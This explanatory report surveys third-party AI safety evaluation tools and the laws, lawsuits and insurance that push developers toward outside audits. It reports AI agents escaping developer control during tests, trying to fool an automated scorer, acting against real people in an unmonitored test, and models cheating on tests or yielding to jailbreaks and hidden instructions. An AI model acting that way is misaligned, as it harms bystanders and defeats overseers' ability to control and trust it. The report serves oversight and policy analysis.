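A safety tool is third-party if an organisation separate from the model developers controls it, deciding what it measures or blocks and what goes into the next version. A developer doesn't make its own tool third-party just by publishing it for anyone to use. Suppose a developer releases an honesty test that leaves out a kind of lie its own models often tell. Outsiders could add the missing questions to their own copies, but the developer would still control the official version, and most people would quote scores from that one.

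### Hard cases: Petri, guard models and a shared jailbreak scale

Petri is a free tool for testing how an AI model behaves. The user describes a scenario, and an AI model called the auditor acts it out with the model being tested, inventing messages and tool results. Another model then scores the transcript for behaviour such as deception. Anthropic launched Petri in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

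Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, an AI evaluation nonprofit, so that others would see its results as neutral. Mitchell (2026) reported the change on 8 May in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*. But Anthropic's researchers designed Petri and wrote many of its scenarios, including 70 added in January, according to Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), so it may still lack scenarios for dangers they overlooked. Anthropic also did not say in its announcement who would pay for Meridian's work.

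Some developers release guard models, such as Meta's Llama Guard. These are classifiers that a business can download and use to screen the inputs and outputs of whatever model it runs. A business can retrain its own copy, but the official model remains a developer's tool, not a third-party one, as long as Meta decides what new versions treat as harmful.

Developers can also agree on a common measure. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. The scale gives each jailbreak four scores from zero to three, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. The most important score measures how much the jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do with other tools. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the draft before then.

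The Forum's scale isn't third-party, and its design suits developers. The same jailbreak will score lower as other tools improve, which helps a company decide what to fix first. But a regulator tracking whether the total danger was rising would need a fixed scale.

### Running tests: Inspect

AISI, the British institute, has published its testing software, Inspect, free of charge since May 2024. UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* illustrates it with a test of whether a model can keep track of what people believe. In one question, Hannah moves a sweater to the pantry, and the model has to say where she will look for it. The test has three parts:

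- The dataset pairs each question with its correct answer, here "pantry".
- The solver is the procedure for getting an answer. In this test, it has the model reason step by step, answer, and then criticise its own answer.
- The scorer compares the answer with the correct one. Because the model may reply at length, another model makes the comparison.

An evaluator can run the same test on another company's model by changing the model's name and supplying an access key. The UK AI Security Institute argues that without a shared framework, teams spend their time on setup code, struggle to build on one another's work and cannot easily reproduce results.

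According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*, Apollo Research gave up its own software after trying Inspect for three months, and METR has built its evaluation platform on Inspect. A companion collection, Inspect Evals, has more than 200 ready-made tests.

The collection has had little money for upkeep. Its maintainers said in an appeal on the fundraising site Manifund that they expected £53,000 from AISI for three months, and that a new tax requirement had reduced what they could spend.

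Good tools don't prevent bad decisions about how to use them. On 18 June 2026, AISI published its Engineering Playbook, which covers how to match containment to a test's risk. The next month, AISI's agents acted against real people in a test that nobody was monitoring.

### Reading transcripts: Docent

A single agent transcript can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long. Transluce's Docent uses AI models to summarise transcripts, group them and search them for particular behaviour.

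Transluce used its tool Docent to examine GPT-4o's attempts at InterCode, a common benchmark for cyber risk. The agent had been calling software packages that were missing from the test environment. When Transluce added them, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 68.6% to 78%, so the original test had underestimated the model.

Transluce also used Docent to examine why GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points below the older GPT-5 Codex on another benchmark, Terminal-Bench. According to 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, Transluce traced the difference to time limits, since the newer model ran out of time in 49% of attempts and the older one in 29%. Someone who saw only the scores might have concluded that the newer model was less capable.

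In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) used AI scanners to check transcripts for four kinds of benchmark flaw, such as a correct answer that the model could find in its environment. They built the scanners with Inspect Scout, a transcript analysis tool that Meridian Labs developed with AISI. The scanners found problems in five widely used benchmarks, including some problems that a person reading a random sample of transcripts would probably have missed. They also missed some problems, and their accuracy varied a lot between benchmarks.

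An evaluator can compensate for missed flaws by reading more transcripts. Suppose 5% of a benchmark's transcripts contain a flaw, and a human reader recognises 80% of flaws. Each transcript then has a 0.05 × 0.80 = 4% chance of revealing one. The chance of finding nothing in 75 transcripts is 0.96⁷⁵, or just under 5%, so 75 clean transcripts are enough to rule out a flaw rate that high with 95% confidence. With a scanner that detects only half of all flaws, the evaluator would need about 120.

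### Comparing developers: the AI Security Leaderboard

FAR.AI launched its AI Security Leaderboard on 29 July 2026 to compare developers' safeguards on one scale. Alongside it, Timm and colleagues published a minimal standard: a model should not reliably help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks when someone uses a well-known jailbreak or an easily found combination of jailbreaks. They set the standard so that developers can meet it with publicly described defences, which several companies already use.

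They collected 67 techniques, such as giving the model a false role or encoding the request, which can combine into more than 100 million different jailbreaks. They tested 1,500 of these in three rounds, dropping the weak ones early to save money:

| Round | Harmful requests in each field | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 50% |
| 2 | 24 new ones | 50% |
| 3 | All 72 | 75% |

Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed the standard. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) estimates that finding a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would cost more than $14,200. This figure is a statistical lower limit because the search found no such jailbreak.

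A newer version of a model isn't always safer. Expert-built attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in each of the other four fields, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more.

The counts for the weaker models are probably too low. Three automatic graders had to agree before an attack counted as a success. People checked 600 answers and found that the graders had missed 23.6% of the successful attacks and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. If the same error rates applied to every jailbreak, one that worked on 90% of requests would appear to work on only about 69%, and FAR.AI would not count it as universal. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed some jailbreaks, but they trust the ranking because the error rates were similar enough across models.

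Models rank differently on other measures. Gray Swan (2026), an AI security company, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December with 17 benchmarks. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the hardest model to manipulate with hidden instructions, which succeeded 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks. But in tests for cheating, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated 62.8% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time.

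An attack's success also depends on whether it comes in a single message or over a whole conversation. Cisco (2026), which sells AI security products, found that success rates for the same model differed by up to 55 percentage points between the two. A company choosing a model should therefore compare models on the test closest to its own use rather than by overall score.

### Monitoring and filtering for businesses

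Businesses that deploy agents can also get safety tools from companies that don't train frontier models. Redpanda's *See What Your Agent Did* describes a system that records an agent's conversations, including model calls, tool use and errors. If an agent refunded the wrong customer, staff could search the record for the message that led to the refund.

However, the business chooses how much to record. One setting keeps only the outline of each conversation, so staff can see that the agent used a tool but not what anyone wrote. Another keeps nothing. Even a full record helps staff find a mistake only after the agent has made it.

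Outside tools also make it easier to switch model providers. Mozilla.ai makes open tools that let programmers use models from different companies and test safety assumptions without depending on one provider, according to *Building in the Open at Mozilla.ai* (2025). A business with its own filter can keep the same rules when it switches models.

### What common tools add

Developers choose their own tasks and settings, which makes their published results hard to compare. An outside evaluator can run the same test on every developer's models and repeat it when new models come out.

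FAR.AI tested whether models would try to persuade people of harmful views. According to *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, OpenAI and Google made fixes after FAR.AI shared the results. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro improved, but its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, almost never refused. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 tried to persuade people less than 10% of the time. A tester who stopped after Google's fix would have missed the weakness when it returned in Gemini 3 Pro.

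Shared tools also save work. More than 240 people have contributed to Inspect, and a fix by any of them can help every evaluator who uses it. But an unnoticed fault can also affect all those evaluators, so a test that could decide a release is worth repeating with different software.

The third advantage is that no single developer decides what to measure. FAR.AI could publish the price of breaking each company's safeguards, which a company with weak safeguards would be unlikely to do. Some outside tools are only partly independent of developers. Nvidia, which makes its own models, helped develop 12 of the 17 benchmarks in Gray Swan's tracker. Gray Swan funds its own public evaluations and has a policy on conflicts of interest. It also ranked an Nvidia model last on resistance to hidden instructions, with a 94.3% failure rate. That benchmark was not one of the 12, so the result is only weak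 evidence that Nvidia did not shape the ones it worked on in its own favour.

### Leaked and outdated tests

Once a test is public, its questions can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then score well without being any safer. Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI companies, has a benchmark of more than 1,000 harmful requests. Scale AI's *Fortress* explains that only 500 are in the public dataset and that the ranking also uses private ones to guard against this, which means outsiders have to trust Scale AI about the requests they can't read.

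FAR.AI gave the developers an unredacted report before publication, which helps them fix their safeguards but makes the original 1,500 jailbreaks less useful for the next comparison. FAR.AI can partly avoid this problem by testing new combinations of its 67 techniques each time.

Tests also become too easy. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists scores for six developers' models on five tests. Every model scored between 0.92 and 1.00 on four of the tests. Almost all the differences came from the fifth, HarmBench, where scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.98. Grok-4 had the lowest HarmBench score but still averaged 0.84, which hid most of the problem. Models from two other developers, Z.ai and Alibaba, had no scores.

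Even a difficult test gives outdated results if nobody repeats it. By the end of November 2026, Anthropic had released two newer versions of the Claude Fable model that FAR.AI tested in July. In January 2025, Scale AI retired an earlier ranking of models by their resistance to harmful prompts, according to its *Adversarial Robustness*.

### Dependence on developers and new owners

Outside tools often need the developers' cooperation. To test a closed model with Inspect, an evaluator needs an access key from a company that offers the model, which the company can withdraw. Many tools also use a developer's model as a judge. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) describes using Docent on 2,184 transcripts with OpenAI's GPT-5 as the judge, and FAR.AI's graders ran on GPT-5.4-mini. If OpenAI changed or retired those models, evaluators might not be able to compare new scores with old ones. A downloaded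 open-weight judge avoids this problem because no company can withdraw or change the evaluator's copy.

A tool can also stop being independent when its owner changes. In 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, whose website hosts the public FORTRESS questions and the transcripts that Mohl and colleagues released. The purchase puts a company that makes models in charge of a site where outsiders publish materials for testing them. Nvidia may never interfere, but outsiders will have to rely on it not to. OpenAI's reported interest in buying Goodfire raised a similar problem.

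If a future owner weakened Inspect, users could continue from an earlier version because its licence lets anyone copy and change the code, though they would have to find people and money to maintain it. Docent's users have less protection because most of them work on Transluce's own servers. Transluce sets up separate installations only by arrangement, mainly for large customers and those with sensitive data. A leaderboard is even harder to replace, because a copy of its software would not come with the reputation of the people who ran it.

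Funding can create dependence even without a sale. FAR.AI secured more than $30 million in commitments from several funders in 2025. One was the AI Safety Fund, which the developers' Frontier Model Forum supports, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Having several funders makes it easier for FAR.AI to publish results that developers dislike, as it did in July. Several tools also depend on the same few people. JJ Allaire, who created Inspect, founded Meridian Labs, which now develops Petri too.

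### Who uses the tools

Developers use outside tools, although most of the evidence comes from the toolmakers. Transluce lists more than 25 organisations that have used Docent, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and reports that it contributed to the safety analysis before Claude 4's release. The AI Security Institute says staff at frontier developers were among Inspect's early contributors. None of this shows that a tool's findings changed a decision to release a model. FAR.AI's account of the fixes at OpenAI and Google is better evidence of influence, but FAR.AI is describing the results of its own testing.

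There is much less evidence about businesses that deploy models. Transluce names the investment firm Bridgewater Associates and a start-up, Penrose, as users of Docent, but does not say what either changed as a result. Public evidence is lacking on whether the filters and monitors that businesses get from outside suppliers reduce misuse.

Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, thinks independent rankings are particularly useful to companies that host open-weight models themselves, since they need to know how well a model behaves by default. He hopes Gray Swan's tracker will start a "race to the top" on safety, but the tracker is too new for anyone to know whether it will lead customers to choose safer models.

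## Laws, liability and insurance as reasons to accept outside checks

Independent rankings may one day win safer developers more customers. Until then, developers can refuse most outside checks with little consequence unless a law, a court, an insurer or a large customer penalizes them for it.

A developer that cares only about money will skip a check if it gains more by skipping than it expects to lose. The expected loss is the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. Suppose a company has an annual turnover of $40 billion and faces a fine of 3% of turnover, or $1.2 billion. If it has a 20% chance of getting caught, the expected cost of skipping the check is:

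0.20 × $1.2 billion = $240 million

Whether that is enough depends on what the check would cost. This company takes in about $770 million a week. If the check delayed a release by three weeks and the company lost a tenth of its sales in that time, it would lose about $230 million, so it would do slightly better to accept the check. But if regulators usually imposed only a tenth of the maximum fine, the expected cost of skipping would fall to $24 million, and the company would skip. (The figures are illustrative.)

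Doubling the chance of getting caught has the same effect as doubling the fine, and may be easier. For example, if developers must publish every audit, anyone can notice a missing one, though it is much harder to notice that an audit overlooked something.

### The main rules as of November 2026

| Rule | Who it covers | Outside check | Who picks the checker | Penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
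| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk | The code asks for an independent evaluation, with two exceptions | The developer | For breaching the Act, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties began in August 2025; the Act allows fines from August 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | A yearly audit of compliance | The developer | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation | Signed in July 2026; audits start in January 2028 |
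| California SB 813 | Developers that volunteer | An assessment by an organisation the state has approved | The developer, from the approved organisations | None for declining | Signed in September 2026; takes effect in January 2027 |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors | None required, but auditors must register | The company that wants the audit | Unregistered auditors may not do the work | Signed in September 2026; registration compulsory from January 2029 |
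| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | None required | Not applicable | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| White House Accord | The six companies that signed | An external auditor or evaluator | The company | None | Voluntary; signed in September 2026 |

Under all of these rules, a developer that needs a checker hires one itself. None of the rules uses random assignment of checkers, which helped make pollution audits in Gujarat more honest.

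### The European code and its two exceptions

The EU has the largest fines. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, but does not itself require an outside evaluator. A developer can show that it complies by following the voluntary Code of Practice or in some other way.

Developers that sign the code agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for each serious risk, in addition to their own tests. They may skip this in two cases:

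- The model is about as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already been through the process, or safer.
- The developer cannot find a qualified evaluator although it started looking early, for example with a public call that stayed open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The first exception saves work on minor updates. But the developer makes the comparison, so if it wrongly judges a new model to be as safe as the old one, it also removes the check that might have caught the mistake. Early jailbreak tests of GPT-6.2 Astra showed that newer versions are not always safer. The second exception is reasonable while there are so few evaluators, but it gives developers little reason to help the field grow.

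The code also leaves room for argument about access. Charnock and colleagues point out that the "appropriate" access it calls for can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois was the first US state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The bill passed the state Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

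The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. An auditor must check each year whether the developer has complied with the act, including its requirement that developers follow their own frameworks.

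Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor a fee, but the fee cannot depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published, though it can require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no notes.

The auditor's report must describe any serious departures from the rules, assess the developer's internal controls in detail and list the auditors' conflicts of interest. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. It also sends a redacted copy to the state.

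This audit checks whether the developer kept its promises, and it doesn't require anyone to test a model. The framework must cover how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but the act does not set a minimum number of outside evaluations. A developer could promise to use outside evaluators "where appropriate", decide that it was never appropriate, and pass the audit. It would still have to disclose the extent of third parties' involvement when it released each model, so the public would find out.

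The fines are also very small. Our company, with $40 billion in turnover, earns $1 million in about 13 minutes. Koivula and Tlaie estimated that independent assessments of a leading developer might cost $10 million to $50 million a year. A compliance audit may cost much less, but even at $5 million, a company that cared only about the fine would skip it every year. The act therefore depends on the embarrassment of having no audit to publish, and on what customers, investors and the attorney general would do about it.

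The act also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The Hugging Face attack may not have qualified. Most of the definition concerns deaths, injuries or catastrophes, such as an incident that causes more than $1 billion in damage. The attack might have fit the remaining category, which covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but the deception must also show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could have argued that its agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, as the outside investigators concluded.

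Illinois probably had more influence on what developers do internally than these definitions suggest. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The summaries cover a stage that outsiders have seldom seen, but they are exempt from the state's freedom of information law.

### California's register of auditors

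California regulated the auditors instead. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that neither law signed on 9 September 2026 requires a developer to have an audit.

AB 1405 requires anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law to register. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or take a job in which a financial or other interest would likely affect their objectivity. They also may not assign an audit to anyone who was responsible for its subject matter at the audited company in the past 12 months. They must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years.

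The rule against reviewing one's own work might prevent METR, which has advised developers on their safety policies, from auditing compliance with a policy it helped to write. The 12-month rule is a sensible compromise for former employees because they can still use what they know after a year away.

SB 813 creates a second tier of state-approved auditors, called independent verification organisations. The deadline for certifying them was 1 January 2028, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney. But on 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order that brought some of the two laws' deadlines forward by about a year. The order also raises the possibility of placing these organisations inside frontier companies.

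One legal reason for developers to volunteer for an audit is that it can help reduce their liability if their AI causes harm. This could be a stronger incentive than the Illinois fine, because damages after a serious accident could run to billions of dollars. It could also encourage developers to look for the most lenient auditor whose audit still provides legal protection. The incentive will improve safety only if the state is strict about which auditors it approves and courts look at what the auditor checked.

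### New York, Washington and the accord

New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to be open about their safety practices but does not require audits. DLA Piper (2026) wrote in July that Illinois had the only AI law in the United States that did. As Wilson Sonsini points out, only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois act, and both it and the RAISE Act expressly rule out private lawsuits for violations. Someone harmed by a model would have to sue under other laws.

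Two members of Congress, one from each party, have released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Under the draft, large developers would hire auditors that the federal government licenses and oversees. Virginia has passed a law that requires officials to study a similar system. A federal system could replace much of the Illinois one, because developers can comply with the Illinois act by meeting federal rules that the state considers at least equivalent, including on audits.

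For now, the main federal commitment is the White House Accord, in which the heads of six companies promised to work with an external auditor or evaluator. It is voluntary and carries no penalty of its own, however likely a company is to be caught breaking it. But a company that breaks a public promise can still face legal risk, because misleading the public may be illegal even when the promise was voluntary. California is using a version of this argument against OpenAI.

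### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* has two legal grounds. The first is the state's unfair competition law, which covers misleading statements by businesses. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models under strict control, but failed to follow its own policies. The second is public nuisance, on the theory that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone with an internet-connected computer.

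California says OpenAI has admitted to more than 80 cases in which agents escaped its control during tests. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The state also accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit singles out the company for a problem that every major AI developer has identified, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He said OpenAI had responded openly, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published. No court has ruled on the claims.

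The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so the total depends on how the court counts violations. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 between them. If it counted each misled customer and there were a million of them, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and a court order to change how the company works. Such an order could matter more than the money because it could slow OpenAI's research.

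Lawsuits like this could make developers either more or less willing to invite outside checks. A developer can show a judge a favourable audit, and OpenAI is already citing independent reports in its defence. But the outside investigators also established that OpenAI had seen warning signs in the weeks before the attack, which supports part of the state's case. A company's lawyers might reasonably advise it to leave the next incident uninvestigated. A developer that searches thoroughly for its own failures will also have more of them to admit than a rival that doesn't.

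Courts could reduce this problem by treating a refusal to investigate as evidence of carelessness. Legislators could also lower the penalties for incidents that a company finds and reports promptly.

It is too early to tell whether the lawsuit has changed anything. OpenAI had announced stronger safeguards before California sued, so they are not evidence of the suit's effect. Medicine provides better evidence that liability can make people more careful. Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black studied US states that limited the damages patients could win for malpractice, and found that patient safety in hospitals generally got worse compared with states that had not changed their rules. However, AI developers have almost no similar cases from which to learn what a court will punish, whereas hospitals have thousands.

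### Insurance that depends on an audit

An insurer can make an audit a condition of cover or charge less to companies that pass one. Suppose a developer wants $5 billion of cover and the insurer thinks there is a 1% chance each year that it will have to pay the full amount. The insurer must charge at least $50 million. If a good audit lowered that estimate to 0.6%, the insurer could charge $20 million less. The developer would then choose to have the audit if it cost less than $20 million, with no need for a law or a fine. (The numbers are invented.)

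Insurance can give developers a reason to accept outside checks only if insurers cover AI risks. Some insurers have asked regulators for permission to exclude them. Brundage and colleagues want governments to approve or reject these requests quickly, so that companies know whether an ordinary policy protects them. They also want governments to buy from frontier developers only if they have explicit cover for AI-related risks. Two of the paper's contributors work for the AI Underwriting Company, which could benefit from such a rule.

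There is no public evidence yet that an insurer has made a frontier developer accept an audit. The German associations that inspected and insured steam boilers show that inspection and insurance can work together, but their history alone cannot show how many explosions they prevented. Insurers also know much more about boilers than about AI. With few past AI disasters to learn from, an insurer can't easily tell whether a good audit should lower its estimate of the chance of a disaster from 1% to 0.6% or only to 0.99%. In the second case, the discount would be only $500,000.

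### Government contracts

Brundage and colleagues also recommend that governments require audits from the AI companies they buy from, with the strictest requirements in fields such as health and defence. A developer that must produce an audit to win a contract is certain to lose the contract without one, so the buyer does not have to detect a violation. Losing a contract with an expected profit of $240 million would therefore deter our hypothetical company as much as its possible $1.2 billion fine.

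Someone needs to check that the requirement is met. In 2019 the US Defense Department's inspector general found that contractors did not consistently use the cybersecurity measures their contracts required. The department had largely relied on contractors to assess themselves, but it later created a programme in which outside assessors check some of them.

The closest evidence in AI is that the US government lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 once the company had added stricter classifiers. This suggests that a developer will change its safeguards quickly when sales depend on it, although the case concerned permission to offer a model to anyone, which is worth far more than a single contract.

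Procurement has less influence on a developer that does not need the government's business. A government that urgently wants the best model may also waive its requirements.

### Legal protection for good-faith testers

Some outsiders test models without an invitation. They may break a company's terms of use by trying jailbreaks, and if they test the systems around a model, they may also risk prosecution for hacking. A safe harbour is a rule that protects them from these consequences if they act in good faith and meet certain conditions.

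The US Justice Department gave security researchers limited legal protection in 2022, when it told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith researchers under the main anti-hacking law. The policy does not stop companies from suing researchers or closing their accounts. Brundage and colleagues therefore want both governments and developers to protect testers who follow established good practice.

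They also warn against leaving a "liability gap", in which nobody is responsible for harm that a test causes. AISI's agents acted against real people during a test in July 2026. If an agent had done serious damage, a very broad safe harbour could have left the victim with no one to sue. A better safe harbour would protect testers from claims by the developer but not from claims by third parties.

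Uninvited testers find useful things. An independent researcher discovered the flaw that exposed METR's unpublished evaluation data. But this case doesn't show the value of legal protection, since the researcher reported the flaw anyway. Nobody has measured how many AI researchers stay silent because they fear a lawsuit or a ban.

Employees who talk to evaluators need protection too. The Illinois act forbids developers from retaliating against safety staff who report serious dangers to the state, to federal authorities or to certain people inside the company. It does not list outside auditors or evaluators among those recipients. An employee who told an auditor about a skipped test would therefore have a weaker claim to protection under the act than one who told the attorney general, even though the auditor might be the first person to ask about it.

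### Objections to compulsory audits

NetChoice (2026), a trade group for technology companies, opposed the Illinois bill, calling its audit requirement an impossible burden because frontier AI has no recognised auditing standards, certified auditors or established methods. This is a good argument against asking auditors to certify that a model is safe, but Illinois asks for something easier. An auditor can already compare a developer's records with its published promises to see whether staff ran the tests they said they would. Developers also have until 2028 to prepare, and evaluators have more reason to train staff and agree on methods when they know they will have clients.

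Standards may still arrive late. Illinois developers need auditors a year before California's registration deadline, unless the governor's order brings it forward.

A more serious worry is checkbox compliance, where developers complete the paperwork without making anyone safer. Illinois can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, so a cautious lawyer will want the framework to promise as little as possible. The lawyer will prefer "We will consider all relevant evidence", which is almost impossible to break, to "We will delay release if a novice can complete this task with the model's help", which is easy to break. The state can penalise a developer that has no framework, but it would struggle to penalise one whose framework is vague.

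Brundage and colleagues share the concern that audits could become box-ticking. They propose a nonprofit body to oversee auditors, modelled on the one that oversees accounting firms in the United States, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. That would help against lazy auditors, but even an excellent auditor can do little when a developer's promises are vague. Someone other than the developer would have to set minimum tests, and neither Illinois nor California has set any.

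Critics also argue that regulation protects large incumbents. A $10 million audit would take 2% of the revenue of a company that earns $500 million, but only 0.025% for one that earns $40 billion. Illinois exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue, which addresses the objection for most start-ups. The exemption does not help companies just above that threshold, or small evaluators that lack the staff for extra paperwork and lose work to large accounting firms.

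Differences between state rules add to the cost. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed California's laws partly because they could increase fragmentation while national and international standards are still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both laws and called for mandatory national requirements based on what models can do. The California laws do not require OpenAI to have an audit, so supporting them committed it to little, but compulsory national rules could be expensive for it.

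Rules can also go out of date quickly. Illinois uses a fixed amount of computing to decide which models to cover, and a more efficient developer might eventually build a dangerous model with less. Newsom vetoed a broader California bill in 2024 partly because it applied strict standards according to a model's size without adequately considering where people used it. Legislators can update a threshold, and from 2029 Illinois officials must recommend in a yearly report any changes they think the act needs. But legislators may take much longer to act on the report than developers take to change their methods.

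A yearly audit has a similar problem because it could cover several models, some of which customers no longer use. Anthropic, for example, released three versions of Claude Fable between June and November 2026. Brundage and colleagues propose combining periodic audits with automatic monitoring and extra reviews after a major release or a serious incident. Illinois could encourage this without amending its law, which already requires auditors to follow best practices, and those can change as the field does.
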